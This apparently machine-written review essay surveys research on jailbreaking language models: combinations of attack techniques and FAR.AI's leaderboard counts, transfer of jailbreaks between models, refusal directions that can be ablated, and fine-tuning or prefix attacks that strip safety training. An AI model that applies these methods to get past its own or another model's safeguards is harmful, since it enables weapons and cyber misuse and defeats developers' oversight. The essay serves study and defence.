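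Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) take a more optimistic view in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, arguing that new jailbreaks mostly recombine older "skills". To test this, they used language models to extract skills from 32 attack papers published over two years, then compressed the skills into a smaller dictionary. They found that they could describe later attacks as combinations of a few earlier skills, and that the descriptions improved as the dictionary grew.

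This kind of description is easy to produce if the dictionary's entries are general enough. With entries such as "indirect wording" and "literary style", poetry can be described as a combination of old skills, but so can almost any text. Training gives better evidence because its results don't depend on whether the descriptions are good. Dabas and colleagues trained models on many combinations of the extracted skills and reported greater resistance to attacks that the training had not included, without a large rise in refusals of harmless requests. They also found that covering more skills mattered more than adding data. Training on old attacks should not have helped against new ones if the two had nothing in common.

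Other large collections of jailbreaks are built on the assumption that attacks recombine existing elements. Wu and colleagues generate prompts by recombining labels, and Hossain and colleagues pair every strategy with every request. Neither method can produce an attack outside its own list, so neither can show how often such attacks occur.

A few dozen headings cover most of the techniques researchers have published, and an unguided search finds several of the same ones. Such a list is a good basis for training and testing, but new techniques still appear, and the list is not evidence that a model is safe against those it omits.

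### Combining techniques that fail alone

If new jailbreaks are largely recombinations, it matters whether techniques that a model resists individually will work together. Shida and colleagues reported that the success rate on gpt-oss-20b rose from 14.3% to 71.4% with a combination of three elements: a table contrasting good and bad responses, an expert role, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence.

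Those percentages come from seven categories of harm. The table alone succeeded in one category, the table with the expert role in two, the role with the confidence rating in three, and the table with the rating in five. All three elements together also succeeded in five, so adding the role to the table and rating did not increase the number.

Shida and colleagues report a separate result for only one of the three elements, so their ablation does not show that the role and the rating fail when used alone. The percentages also come from only seven categories, so even the gap between one success and five could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p ≈ 0.10). The pattern is consistent with one pair of elements producing most of the effect, but seven categories on one model are too few to confirm this.

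In the Italian experiment, the most effective pair of techniques was prefix injection with a mixture of legitimate and harmful goals. It succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), slightly below the 31.1% that Giarrusso and colleagues report for prefix injection overall. Combining techniques can help, as it did in the 2023 tests on GPT-4, but adding more techniques does not reliably make a prompt more effective.

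### FAR.AI's test of combinations

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley, tested combinations of techniques on a far larger scale in the summer of 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote most of them instead of copying public prompts, because they expected companies to have blocked widely circulated wording.

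The techniques have four roles. Each attack uses one of 23 "core strategies" to present the harmful request, for example as the missing part of a fictitious technical manual. The attacker can add any combination of 21 "augmentations", such as a persona or an appeal to false authority. The attacker may then use one of 17 transformations to encode the text or turn it into an image, and one of six scripted follow-ups to ask for more after the model replies. The augmentations alone give about 2.1 million combinations, and Timm and colleagues put the total number of valid attacks at more than 100 million.

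A program assembled 1,000 of these attacks at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. An experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) assembled another 500, also spread evenly, using the additions that tend to work in practice. The researchers tested both sets on four leading models with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

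Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened them in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers tested the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in that domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. The table counts attacks that met this threshold in at least one domain. The costs come from Timm and colleagues and, for the two models that resisted every attack, from the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

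| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They are useful for comparing models but do not measure what a beginner would spend. The last two figures are statistical lower bounds, so a universal jailbreak for those models could cost far more to find this way, or might not exist among these combinations.

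Expert guidance made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tuned the attacks to either model. The gap arose largely because the expert relied on a small set of techniques that raised success rates, while the random attacks included many that made no difference or lowered them.

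The two searches nonetheless found similar weaknesses in the models. Across the ten pairings of the two models with the five domains, the average success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently and did not uncover new kinds. This is evidence that a few techniques account for much of the success, even where hundreds of combinations work, but it is limited because both sets of attacks drew on the same 67 techniques.

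The counts are probably too low. A response counted as a success only if three automated scores, all from GPT-5.4 mini, agreed. On 600 human-labeled responses, this judge counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes. At that miss rate for every attack, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. The miss rate was lower for cyber requests (11.4%) and higher for biological ones (33%), so comparisons between domains are less reliable than the ranking of the models.

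A technique's success also depends on the subject of the request. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the counts in the other four domains were similar or higher on Grok 4.5. xAI's changes therefore did not make the model generally resistant to these techniques.

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered form of these attacks can reliably get actionable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. The standard is deliberately low. It requires defences that other companies have already publicly described and deployed, so the developer of a model that fails could have added more protection. Even a model that passes may be vulnerable to attacks outside the test.

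FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that every weakness the team found belongs to a known class of attack and has an existing defence. The team built its attacks from techniques it already knew, so it could not have found an unknown class. Two of the four models withstood all 1,500 attacks, which supports the claim about defences and shows that a developer can cover a large space of combinations without training on each one.

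The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, since each attack was a fixed text with scripted follow-ups. People who meet a refusal usually try something else. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a Cisco test of 15 closed models. For Anthropic's models, attack success rates rose from the low single digits with one prompt to between 11% and 16% when the attacker could adapt over several turns. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose to nearly 25%. Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, so multi-turn attacks are not always stronger. Cisco's figures cover older models and do not measure universal jailbreaks, so they cannot be compared with FAR.AI's counts.

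Evidence on newer models is similar. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. However, experts at the UK AI Security Institute reached a contrasting result on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How much a failed search rules out

Zero successes in 1,000 tries can still leave most combinations of techniques untested. If a tester has 60 techniques and combines them in order, without repeating any, there are 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs and 60 × 59 × 58 = 205,320 ordered triples.

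The tester draws 1,000 triples at random and none of them works. If a share p of all triples works, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of triples work. That would still allow about 600 of the 205,320 triples to work.

FAR.AI's space contained more than 100 million attacks, so a 0.3% success rate would mean more than 300,000 successful ones. FAR.AI spread its random attacks evenly over core strategies rather than drawing uniformly from triples, so each strategy got only about 43. Zero successes in 43 tries is compatible with a success rate of nearly 7% for that strategy. The expert's 500 attacks are stronger evidence than this suggests because they concentrated on likely candidates, but the same formula does not apply to attacks a person chose.

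How worrying 600 triples would be depends on what they have in common. Suppose one pair of techniques always works, regardless of the third technique or the order. With 58 possible third techniques and 6 orders, that pair would appear in 58 × 6 = 348 triples, so two such pairs would be more than enough to account for all 600. A developer who found one of these pairs and trained the model to resist it could remove hundreds of working combinations at once. If the 600 had nothing in common, the developer would have to find and fix each one separately.

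In the same example, a random search finds some weaknesses more reliably than others. A single technique that always worked would appear in 5% of triples, so 1,000 draws would almost certainly include it. A pair that always worked would appear in only 0.17% of triples, and the search would miss it about 18% of the time. The search would almost certainly miss a triple that worked only as an exact combination. A failed random search is therefore strong evidence that no single technique always works, modest evidence that no pair does, and very little evidence against rare combinations.

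No one can list every combination, and the 1,500 attacks that failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a small sample of them. The results on the weaker models suggest that many working combinations share a few effective parts and are therefore easier to defend against than one would expect from their number. Defences can also depend less on how the parts are combined. Timm and colleagues recommend screening a model's reasoning, output and internal activations as well as its input. An output filter that can read a harmful answer can block it without identifying the combination that produced it.

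## Experiments on why a jailbreak works on several models

The counts in FAR.AI's test imply that at least 116 of the 500 expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though not necessarily in the same domain. Different companies trained the two models.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a search program called GCG to find short, mostly meaningless strings that made a model comply when added after a harmful request. The program needs access to a model's internal calculations, so it can only run on open models, but some of the strings it found also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reported that strings found on the open model Vicuna increased answers that were both harmful and helpful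 by around 24% on four closed models.

A role-play prompt might work on many models because they all learned from similar stories. It is harder to explain why a meaningless string would, since such a string seems likely to exploit an accident of one model's training. But Angell and colleagues describe transfer between models as inconsistent, especially when the target has had heavy safety training, and they cite a 2024 paper by Meade, Patel and Reddy, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

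The reason a jailbreak works on several models matters to both attackers and defenders. If separately trained models share weaknesses, an attacker can prepare a jailbreak on an open model and then use it on a closed one. A developer could also learn about its own model from jailbreaks found on someone else's.

### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

Angell and colleagues proposed that a jailbreak transfers between two models when they represent text in similar ways. Their study, later published as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), covers 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

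As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns every token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers that can be thought of as the coordinates of a point. Prompts that the model treats as similar tend to lie close together. Coordinates are hard to compare between models because the lists may differ in length, and the tenth number in one model need not mean the same as the tenth in another.

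Angell and colleagues measured how similarly two models represent prompts by checking whether both place the same prompts close together. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal vector for the last token of each, at a layer about four-fifths of the way through the model. For each instruction, they then listed the 100 others with the closest vectors. The similarity of two models is the number of instruction-neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the lists share 50 of their 100 entries on average, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Lists drawn at random would share about one entry. They used harmless instructions so that the measure would not depend on how the models refuse.

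The researchers measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on a source model (its average score over ten responses) predicted its success on a target model. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the best of ten target responses scored at least 0.5. They measured predictive power with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source does not help predict success on the target, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly.

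A jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model better (higher AUROC) when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so transfer did not require high similarity. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The evidence is thinner than the study's 380 pairs imply, because the researchers counted each pair twice, once in each direction, and averaged the two directions, which leaves 190 distinct values. In 57 of these pairs, both models come from the same developer and probably share much of their training data, including examples of refusal. Only six models have at least 14 billion parameters, which gives 15 pairs. Three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, so the tighter relationship could largely be due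 to models belonging to the same family.

Model ability could also explain part of the correlation. A jailbreak in a rare language works only on models that can read the language, and two models that can read it may resemble each other in many other ways. The AUROC also measures how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicts its ranking on the target, not how many jailbreaks succeed. A target that resists all but ten of the 10,329 prompts could still have an AUROC close to 1 if those ten were among the strongest on the source. When the AUROC is high, an attacker can use results on the source to choose which jailbreaks to try first, but not to predict how many will work.

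### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". They trained Qwen2.5 7B on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on responses from Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 14B on responses from Gemma 2 27B.

The researchers trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals, because further training can weaken the effects of safety training. The data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

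Similarity rose quickly, then levelled off before the end of training. For the largest pair it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models' lists of 100 neighbours shared about 44 entries at first and about 59 later. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation between models of the same family hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already very similar.

The researchers then tried the jailbreaks that were strong on each student on its teacher. In all three pairs, the teacher's average score on these jailbreaks was higher after distillation than before, whatever threshold they used for "strong". Since the teacher and the collection of jailbreaks had not changed, the increase came from the student: a jailbreak's strength on the student had become a better predictor of whether it would work on the teacher. Strings that a search program optimized against the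 students also transferred better after distillation.

This is better evidence than the correlation, but distillation changes more than similarity. A student that imitates a teacher's answers also picks up the teacher's style and instruction-following habits, which could affect which jailbreaks work on both. Transfer also didn't closely track similarity over time, as similarity levelled off early. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. A useful control would be to train the same student on a third model's responses. Transfer to the original teacher should rise less if it depends on resemblance to that particular teacher.

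Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in models' representations and not just a failure of safety training to generalize, but their results are compatible with either explanation. If two developers pretrain on similar web text and train refusal on similar kinds of request, their models will have similar abilities and similar gaps in safety training. Mismatched generalization therefore also predicts that jailbreaks will transfer between them.

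### The refusal direction

Overlap between neighbours indicates only how alike two models are in general. To study what a jailbreak changes inside them, researchers compare the directions of vectors, usually by cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which means the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The cosine is 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Length has no effect, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1.

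Two random vectors with two entries each can easily have a cosine of 0.5, but random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 entries, their cosine is typically about 0.01 above or below zero.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's representations of harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get a vector. When they removed the component along this vector's direction from the model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the component made the model refuse harmless instructions. They found a direction with these effects in each of several open chat models.

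This experiment altered the models' internal activations, which a user of a chat product cannot do, but it suggests how a prompt might have the same effect. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, the first of which measures refusal, and a plain harmful request is represented as (5, 2). If a jailbreak changes this to (1, 4), it has lowered the refusal number by four and raised the other by two.

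Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of shift for GCG strings. On each of four open models, they optimized 100 strings for each of 100 harmful questions, then tried every string on the other 99 questions, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

The push away from refusal was the best predictor of success on three of the four models. With the other measures at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by about 37 on Llama 2. On Vicuna, how strongly the original question pointed toward refusal mattered more. Sideways shifts had smaller effects, helping the jailbreak on two models and hindering it on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original question and the new one explained little.

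Most of this evidence concerns transfer between questions on a single model. The researchers also tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, and strings from Llama worked better on Qwen than the reverse. The push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to analyse. Representational similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why transfer worked better in one of them. The target model's resistance must also matter, and a more resistant source model may produce stronger strings. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, which hid this kind of asymmetry.

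*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later found a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, and because the request is unclear. The safety-related directions resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Steering a model along any of the directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of internal features, with additional features that determine the style of the refusal. Removing a direction left several other components of refusal in place.

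*Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety in many languages, summarizes two further results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marks the request as harmful. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, as the theory of competing objectives would predict.

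### Different jailbreaks, similar shifts

If refusal depends on a few directions, jailbreaks with very different wording may all work by changing the same internal quantity. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) on four open chat models, using 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak, most of them from the 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues.

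The researchers focused on the jailbreak types that worked well on each model. For every request, they subtracted the model's representation of the plain version from its representation of the jailbreak version, both taken from a middle layer at the end of the instruction. They averaged these differences over many requests to get one "jailbreak vector" for each type, which shows how that type typically shifts the representation of a request.

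Within each model, every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The vectors for prompts that ask for a Wikipedia article were slightly less similar to the others. A cosine of 0.5 can arise when two vectors share one component and each has an equally large component of its own, as with (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). If jailbreak vectors were built this way, half of each vector (measured by squared length) would be common to all types and half would be specific to one, but real vectors may not divide so neatly.

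The part of the shift specific to each jailbreak type was large enough to tell the types apart. When the researchers plotted the shifts for individual prompts, those of the same type clustered together. Even the shifts from GCG strings did so, although the strings differed between requests and shared no readable meaning.

The researchers then tested whether the common part had any effect. They collected prompts that had succeeded as jailbreaks, 20 for each type, and subtracted a single type's vector from the model's activations while it processed them. On average, at most 14% of the prompts still worked, and for many of the vectors fewer than 1% did. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left between 57% and 71% working. One type's vector usually stopped the other types as well, even when one type relied on competing objectives and the other on mismatched generalization. The GCG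 vector stopped every prompt on the three models for which the researchers had built one.

Conversely, adding a jailbreak vector while the model processed plain harmful requests produced harmful answers in 27% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the jailbreak type, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

These results show that the types of jailbreak have something in common, but it may be an effect of their success rather than its cause. The researchers chose types that succeed and measured them at the end of the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found that activations encode the decision to refuse. Successful jailbreaks all end with the model not refusing, so their vectors would share a component there even if the jailbreaks worked in different ways. A single intervention may therefore counter several types that have different causes. Comparing the vectors at earlier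 layers, or including jailbreaks that failed, would help to separate a shared cause from a shared outcome.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested whether jailbreaks share a cause, namely that they make a request look less harmful to the model. They built a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewordings. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks pointed less strongly in this direction at the end of the instruction than plain requests did. However, larger reductions did not consistently go with higher success rates. Prompts that hid the request among poetry tasks produced one of the largest reductions but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play prompt with an evil confidant produced a much smaller reduction on Qwen 14B and succeeded 97% of the time.

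That pattern is hard to explain with one mechanism. Some jailbreaks may work mainly by hiding the harm, while others leave it visible and outweigh the model's tendency to refuse. The study also excluded the attacks most likely to look different, including those that need several turns and those that use Base64 or a simple letter cipher, which are among the clearest examples of mismatched generalization. A harmful task split into harmless requests would probably look different too, because there is no refusal to suppress.

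The experiments therefore support the idea that jailbreaks work through a small number of internal mechanisms better than the idea that there are only a few jailbreak techniques. Many techniques may pass through the same late stage of processing, and identifying that stage does not reduce the number of techniques. But a developer who monitors internal activations there could catch a technique that nobody has listed, which is a reason to do so.

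### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

Some models accept images as well as text, and an attacker can optimize an image the way GCG optimizes a string. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that such images almost never transferred to other models. This suggests that shared representations are not enough for a jailbreak to transfer.

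The researchers studied more than 40 open vision-language models. Each optimized image jailbroke the model it was made for within 500 optimization steps, usually on many different harmful requests. The images failed on essentially every other model, even those with the same image encoder or underlying language model as the original model. An image optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

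The researchers then tested whether jailbreaks transferred between nearly identical models. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. The attacked model's answers scored about 87.5%.

| Target, compared with the attacked model | Effect of the image on the target |
|---|---|
| Same starting point, with additional training data | Score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
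| Same model after three passes through the training data instead of one | Score of about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
| Same starting point, trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |

Attacking eight models highly similar to a target at once produced strong transfer to most of the targets, but still none to the model trained in two stages. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no mathematical definition of "highly similar". They conclude only that a serious effort mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, not that such jailbreaks are impossible.

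Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both the text and the image results. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its representations. For example, one network might represent an input by two numbers and output the first. Another might store the same numbers in the opposite order and output the one in the second position. The two networks always give the same output, so any change to the input affects both equally. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first stored number in each network, the first network's output rises by 1 and the second's does not change.

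The proof covers a more general case in which the second network's representations are a rotated version of the first's. An attack on the input transfers perfectly, but the effect of an attack on the representations depends on the rotation. If the rotation is random, the attack on the representations is as likely to help as to harm, and the average size of its effect shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With 4,096 dimensions, the average size would be about 1.2% of the effect on the original network.

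Text reaches every model as the same symbols. Most of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied use a projector, a small network that converts an image into vectors for the language model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper by Gupta and colleagues, argues that an image acts like an attack on representations because each model has its own projector.

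Several experiments support this account. Gupta and colleagues optimized "soft prompts", which are vectors fed directly into a language model in place of words. Soft prompts optimized on one model seldom had any effect on separately trained models, even those that used vectors of the same length, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in further fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between the representations of these versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Text jailbreaks also often transfer to fine-tuned versions of a model, and *One Leak Away* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy in predicting which ones will. Gupta and colleagues also optimized text strings against pairs of vision-language models from the same collection in which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. The strings worked on other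 models in the collection up to 100% of the time, although they failed completely on some.

Two models can organize text in nearly the same way while storing it in unrelated coordinates, so a cosine below 0.05 is compatible with the finding by Angell and colleagues that separately trained models have much in common. In the example with two stored numbers, swapping their order turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the cosine between these is 0. The swap doesn't change the distances between points, so every input keeps the same neighbours and the neighbour overlap is perfect. On this account, text jailbreaks need only the shared organization, while image jailbreaks and soft prompts also need matching coordinates.

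The theory's weak point is its assumption that the networks compute the same function. It proves that attacks on the input transfer between such networks, but real models from different developers compute different functions. The theory does not explain why those models should behave alike on a strange prompt, a question the distillation experiments address more directly. Gupta and colleagues also note that real networks differ by more than a rotation, that their soft-prompt attacks varied a great deal from run to run, and that their image experiments covered only models with a separate projector.

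### From open models to closed ones

Researchers outside the company cannot measure neighbour overlap or a refusal direction in a model that is available only through a chat window or an API. They must measure open models instead and then check whether the same text works on the closed model.

In the distillation test, the students learned only from the teachers' text, which is what a closed service provides, yet this training made jailbreaks found on the students more likely to work on the teachers. Keeping a model's parameters secret may therefore offer less protection against transferred jailbreaks than it seems to. But the largest teacher had 27 billion parameters, and the test covered only refusals learned in training.

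Jailbreaks could transfer more easily between models as models improve. Angell et al. and Gupta et al. both refer to the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models converge on similar representations as they grow, even if they learned from different data. If this is right, more of the same jailbreaks should work on leading models from rival companies over time, unless the companies' defences diverge.

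FAR.AI's results suggest that models' defences can differ a lot. None of the attacks that were universal on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two resistant models may represent these prompts differently, they may have better safety training, or a filter may have stopped the answers. The success counts are consistent with all three explanations. To distinguish between them, a company would have to run the attacks on its own model with the filters switched off and compare the activations with those of a model on which the attacks worked.

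## Experiments on further fine-tuning

A company that adopts an open model often trains it further on its own data, and some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. Such training could make a model answer harmful requests it used to refuse. Jailbreaks found on the original model might still work on the fine-tuned one. If someone has hidden a trigger for harmful behaviour in a model, later safety training might fail to remove it.

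Researchers have mostly tested these possibilities separately, and a result on one doesn't show whether the others are true. For example, a fine-tuned model could refuse every plain harmful request and still comply with all the jailbreaks that worked on the original model.

### Training on harmful and harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and measured how often the models then complied with harmful instructions. They had access to Llama 2's parameters, but could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo only by uploading training examples to OpenAI's service. The test had 330 instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of responses that received the most harmful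 score before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient character | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

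The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, standing instructions placed before the user's text. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of the harmful examples appeared in the test, so the models had not simply memorized them.

The examples of an obedient character contained nothing harmful, but they taught the model to adopt a new identity that always follows instructions, which is a form of role-play. Before fine-tuning, both models refused harmful requests even when the system prompt gave them this identity, so fine-tuning reopened a route that safety training had closed. The test prompts also addressed the model by its new name, so the figures may not apply outside that role. Filtering the training data with GPT-4 would not have prevented this, because GPT-4 flagged all 100 of the harmful examples but none of the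 ten examples of the obedient character.

Ordinary data damaged the model's safety less, but a customer who trains on it has no reason to suspect any damage. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may work against refusal, as the theory of competing objectives would predict. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

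Mixing refusals into the training data lowered the rate, but no mixture brought it back to its original level. When the researchers added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 250 refusals to Alpaca lowered it from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 gave almost the same result (22.1%).

### Training on a single prompt

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft later weakened the safeguards of 15 open models by training each on only one prompt. The models had 7 billion to 20 billion parameters and came from six families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The prompt asked for an alarming fake news story. It did not mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content, as Microsoft (2026) pointed out in a blog post.

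Russinovich and colleagues took a kind of reinforcement learning that developers normally use to make models more helpful and better behaved, and used it instead in training that favoured detailed compliance over refusal.

The effect spread far beyond fake news. On Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of request, the attack success rate for gpt-oss-20b rose from 13% to 93%, and it reached at least 60% in every category. On StrongREJECT, the rate rose less, from 0% to 46%.

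"A single prompt" also understates the amount of training. A second language model scored many different answers to the prompt, and those scores provided a good deal of information about what counts as compliance. The researchers adjusted the training settings for each model family. One prompt in this experiment and ten examples in the 2023 one are therefore not comparable amounts of training.

An attack can make a model less useful as well as less safe, so Russinovich and colleagues scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of the model's original ability that remained. Across the 15 models, training on a single prompt averaged 79%, and removing the refusal direction, the method Arditi and colleagues described, averaged 69%. On gpt-oss-20b, however, removing the direction had a higher attack success rate than single-prompt training on three of the five safety tests.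 Single-prompt training also lowered this model's instruction-following score from 0.69 to 0.59.

The researchers then looked for changes beyond refusal. They asked Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, and the average rating fell from 7.97 before training to 5.96 after it. The drop could mean that the model now represents the requests as less harmful, or that training lowered the ratings it outputs without changing the underlying representation.

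A second experiment compared the main directions linked to refusal in Gemma 2 9B before and after training. Removing the original directions from the safety-trained model cut its refusals from 100% to 28.6% on 42 harmful prompts. Removing the directions found after training cut refusals only to 61.9%. The two sets of directions partly overlapped, so training seems to have altered the internal basis of refusal without erasing it.

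Microsoft's post recommends that teams test a model for safety as well as ability whenever they adapt it. Microsoft does not conclude that safety training is ineffective.

### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a little fine-tuning can undo safety training because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They called this shallow safety alignment. If those tokens don't begin a refusal, the model continues much as its base model would.

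Refusals have very uniform openings. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also forced base models, which had no safety training, to begin with a short apology and refusal. This lowered the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Text that begins by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it, and the base models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore make a model do well on a test by changing only how its responses begin.

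To see whether it had done so in practice, the researchers compared chat models with their base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

Suppose the first token either begins a refusal or does not. If the chat model gives a refusal a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is 0.96 ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.90), or about 2.05. If both models give the same probability, the divergence is zero. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer.

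The usual training methods do little to correct this. People who write example refusals don't normally begin them with half of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model generates. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it has few chances to learn to recover from one.

If a model's safety training is shallow, it should be easy to jailbreak the model by supplying the start of a harmful answer. As the researchers supplied more tokens of such an answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Shallow safety training helps explain why prefix injection worked in the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues.

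On this account, a few steps of fine-tuning should be enough to change how a chat model begins its answers. For each token in an example answer, training imposes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gives a compliant first token a probability of 0.001, the penalty is about 6.9, while a later token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7. The first training steps should therefore mostly change the opening.

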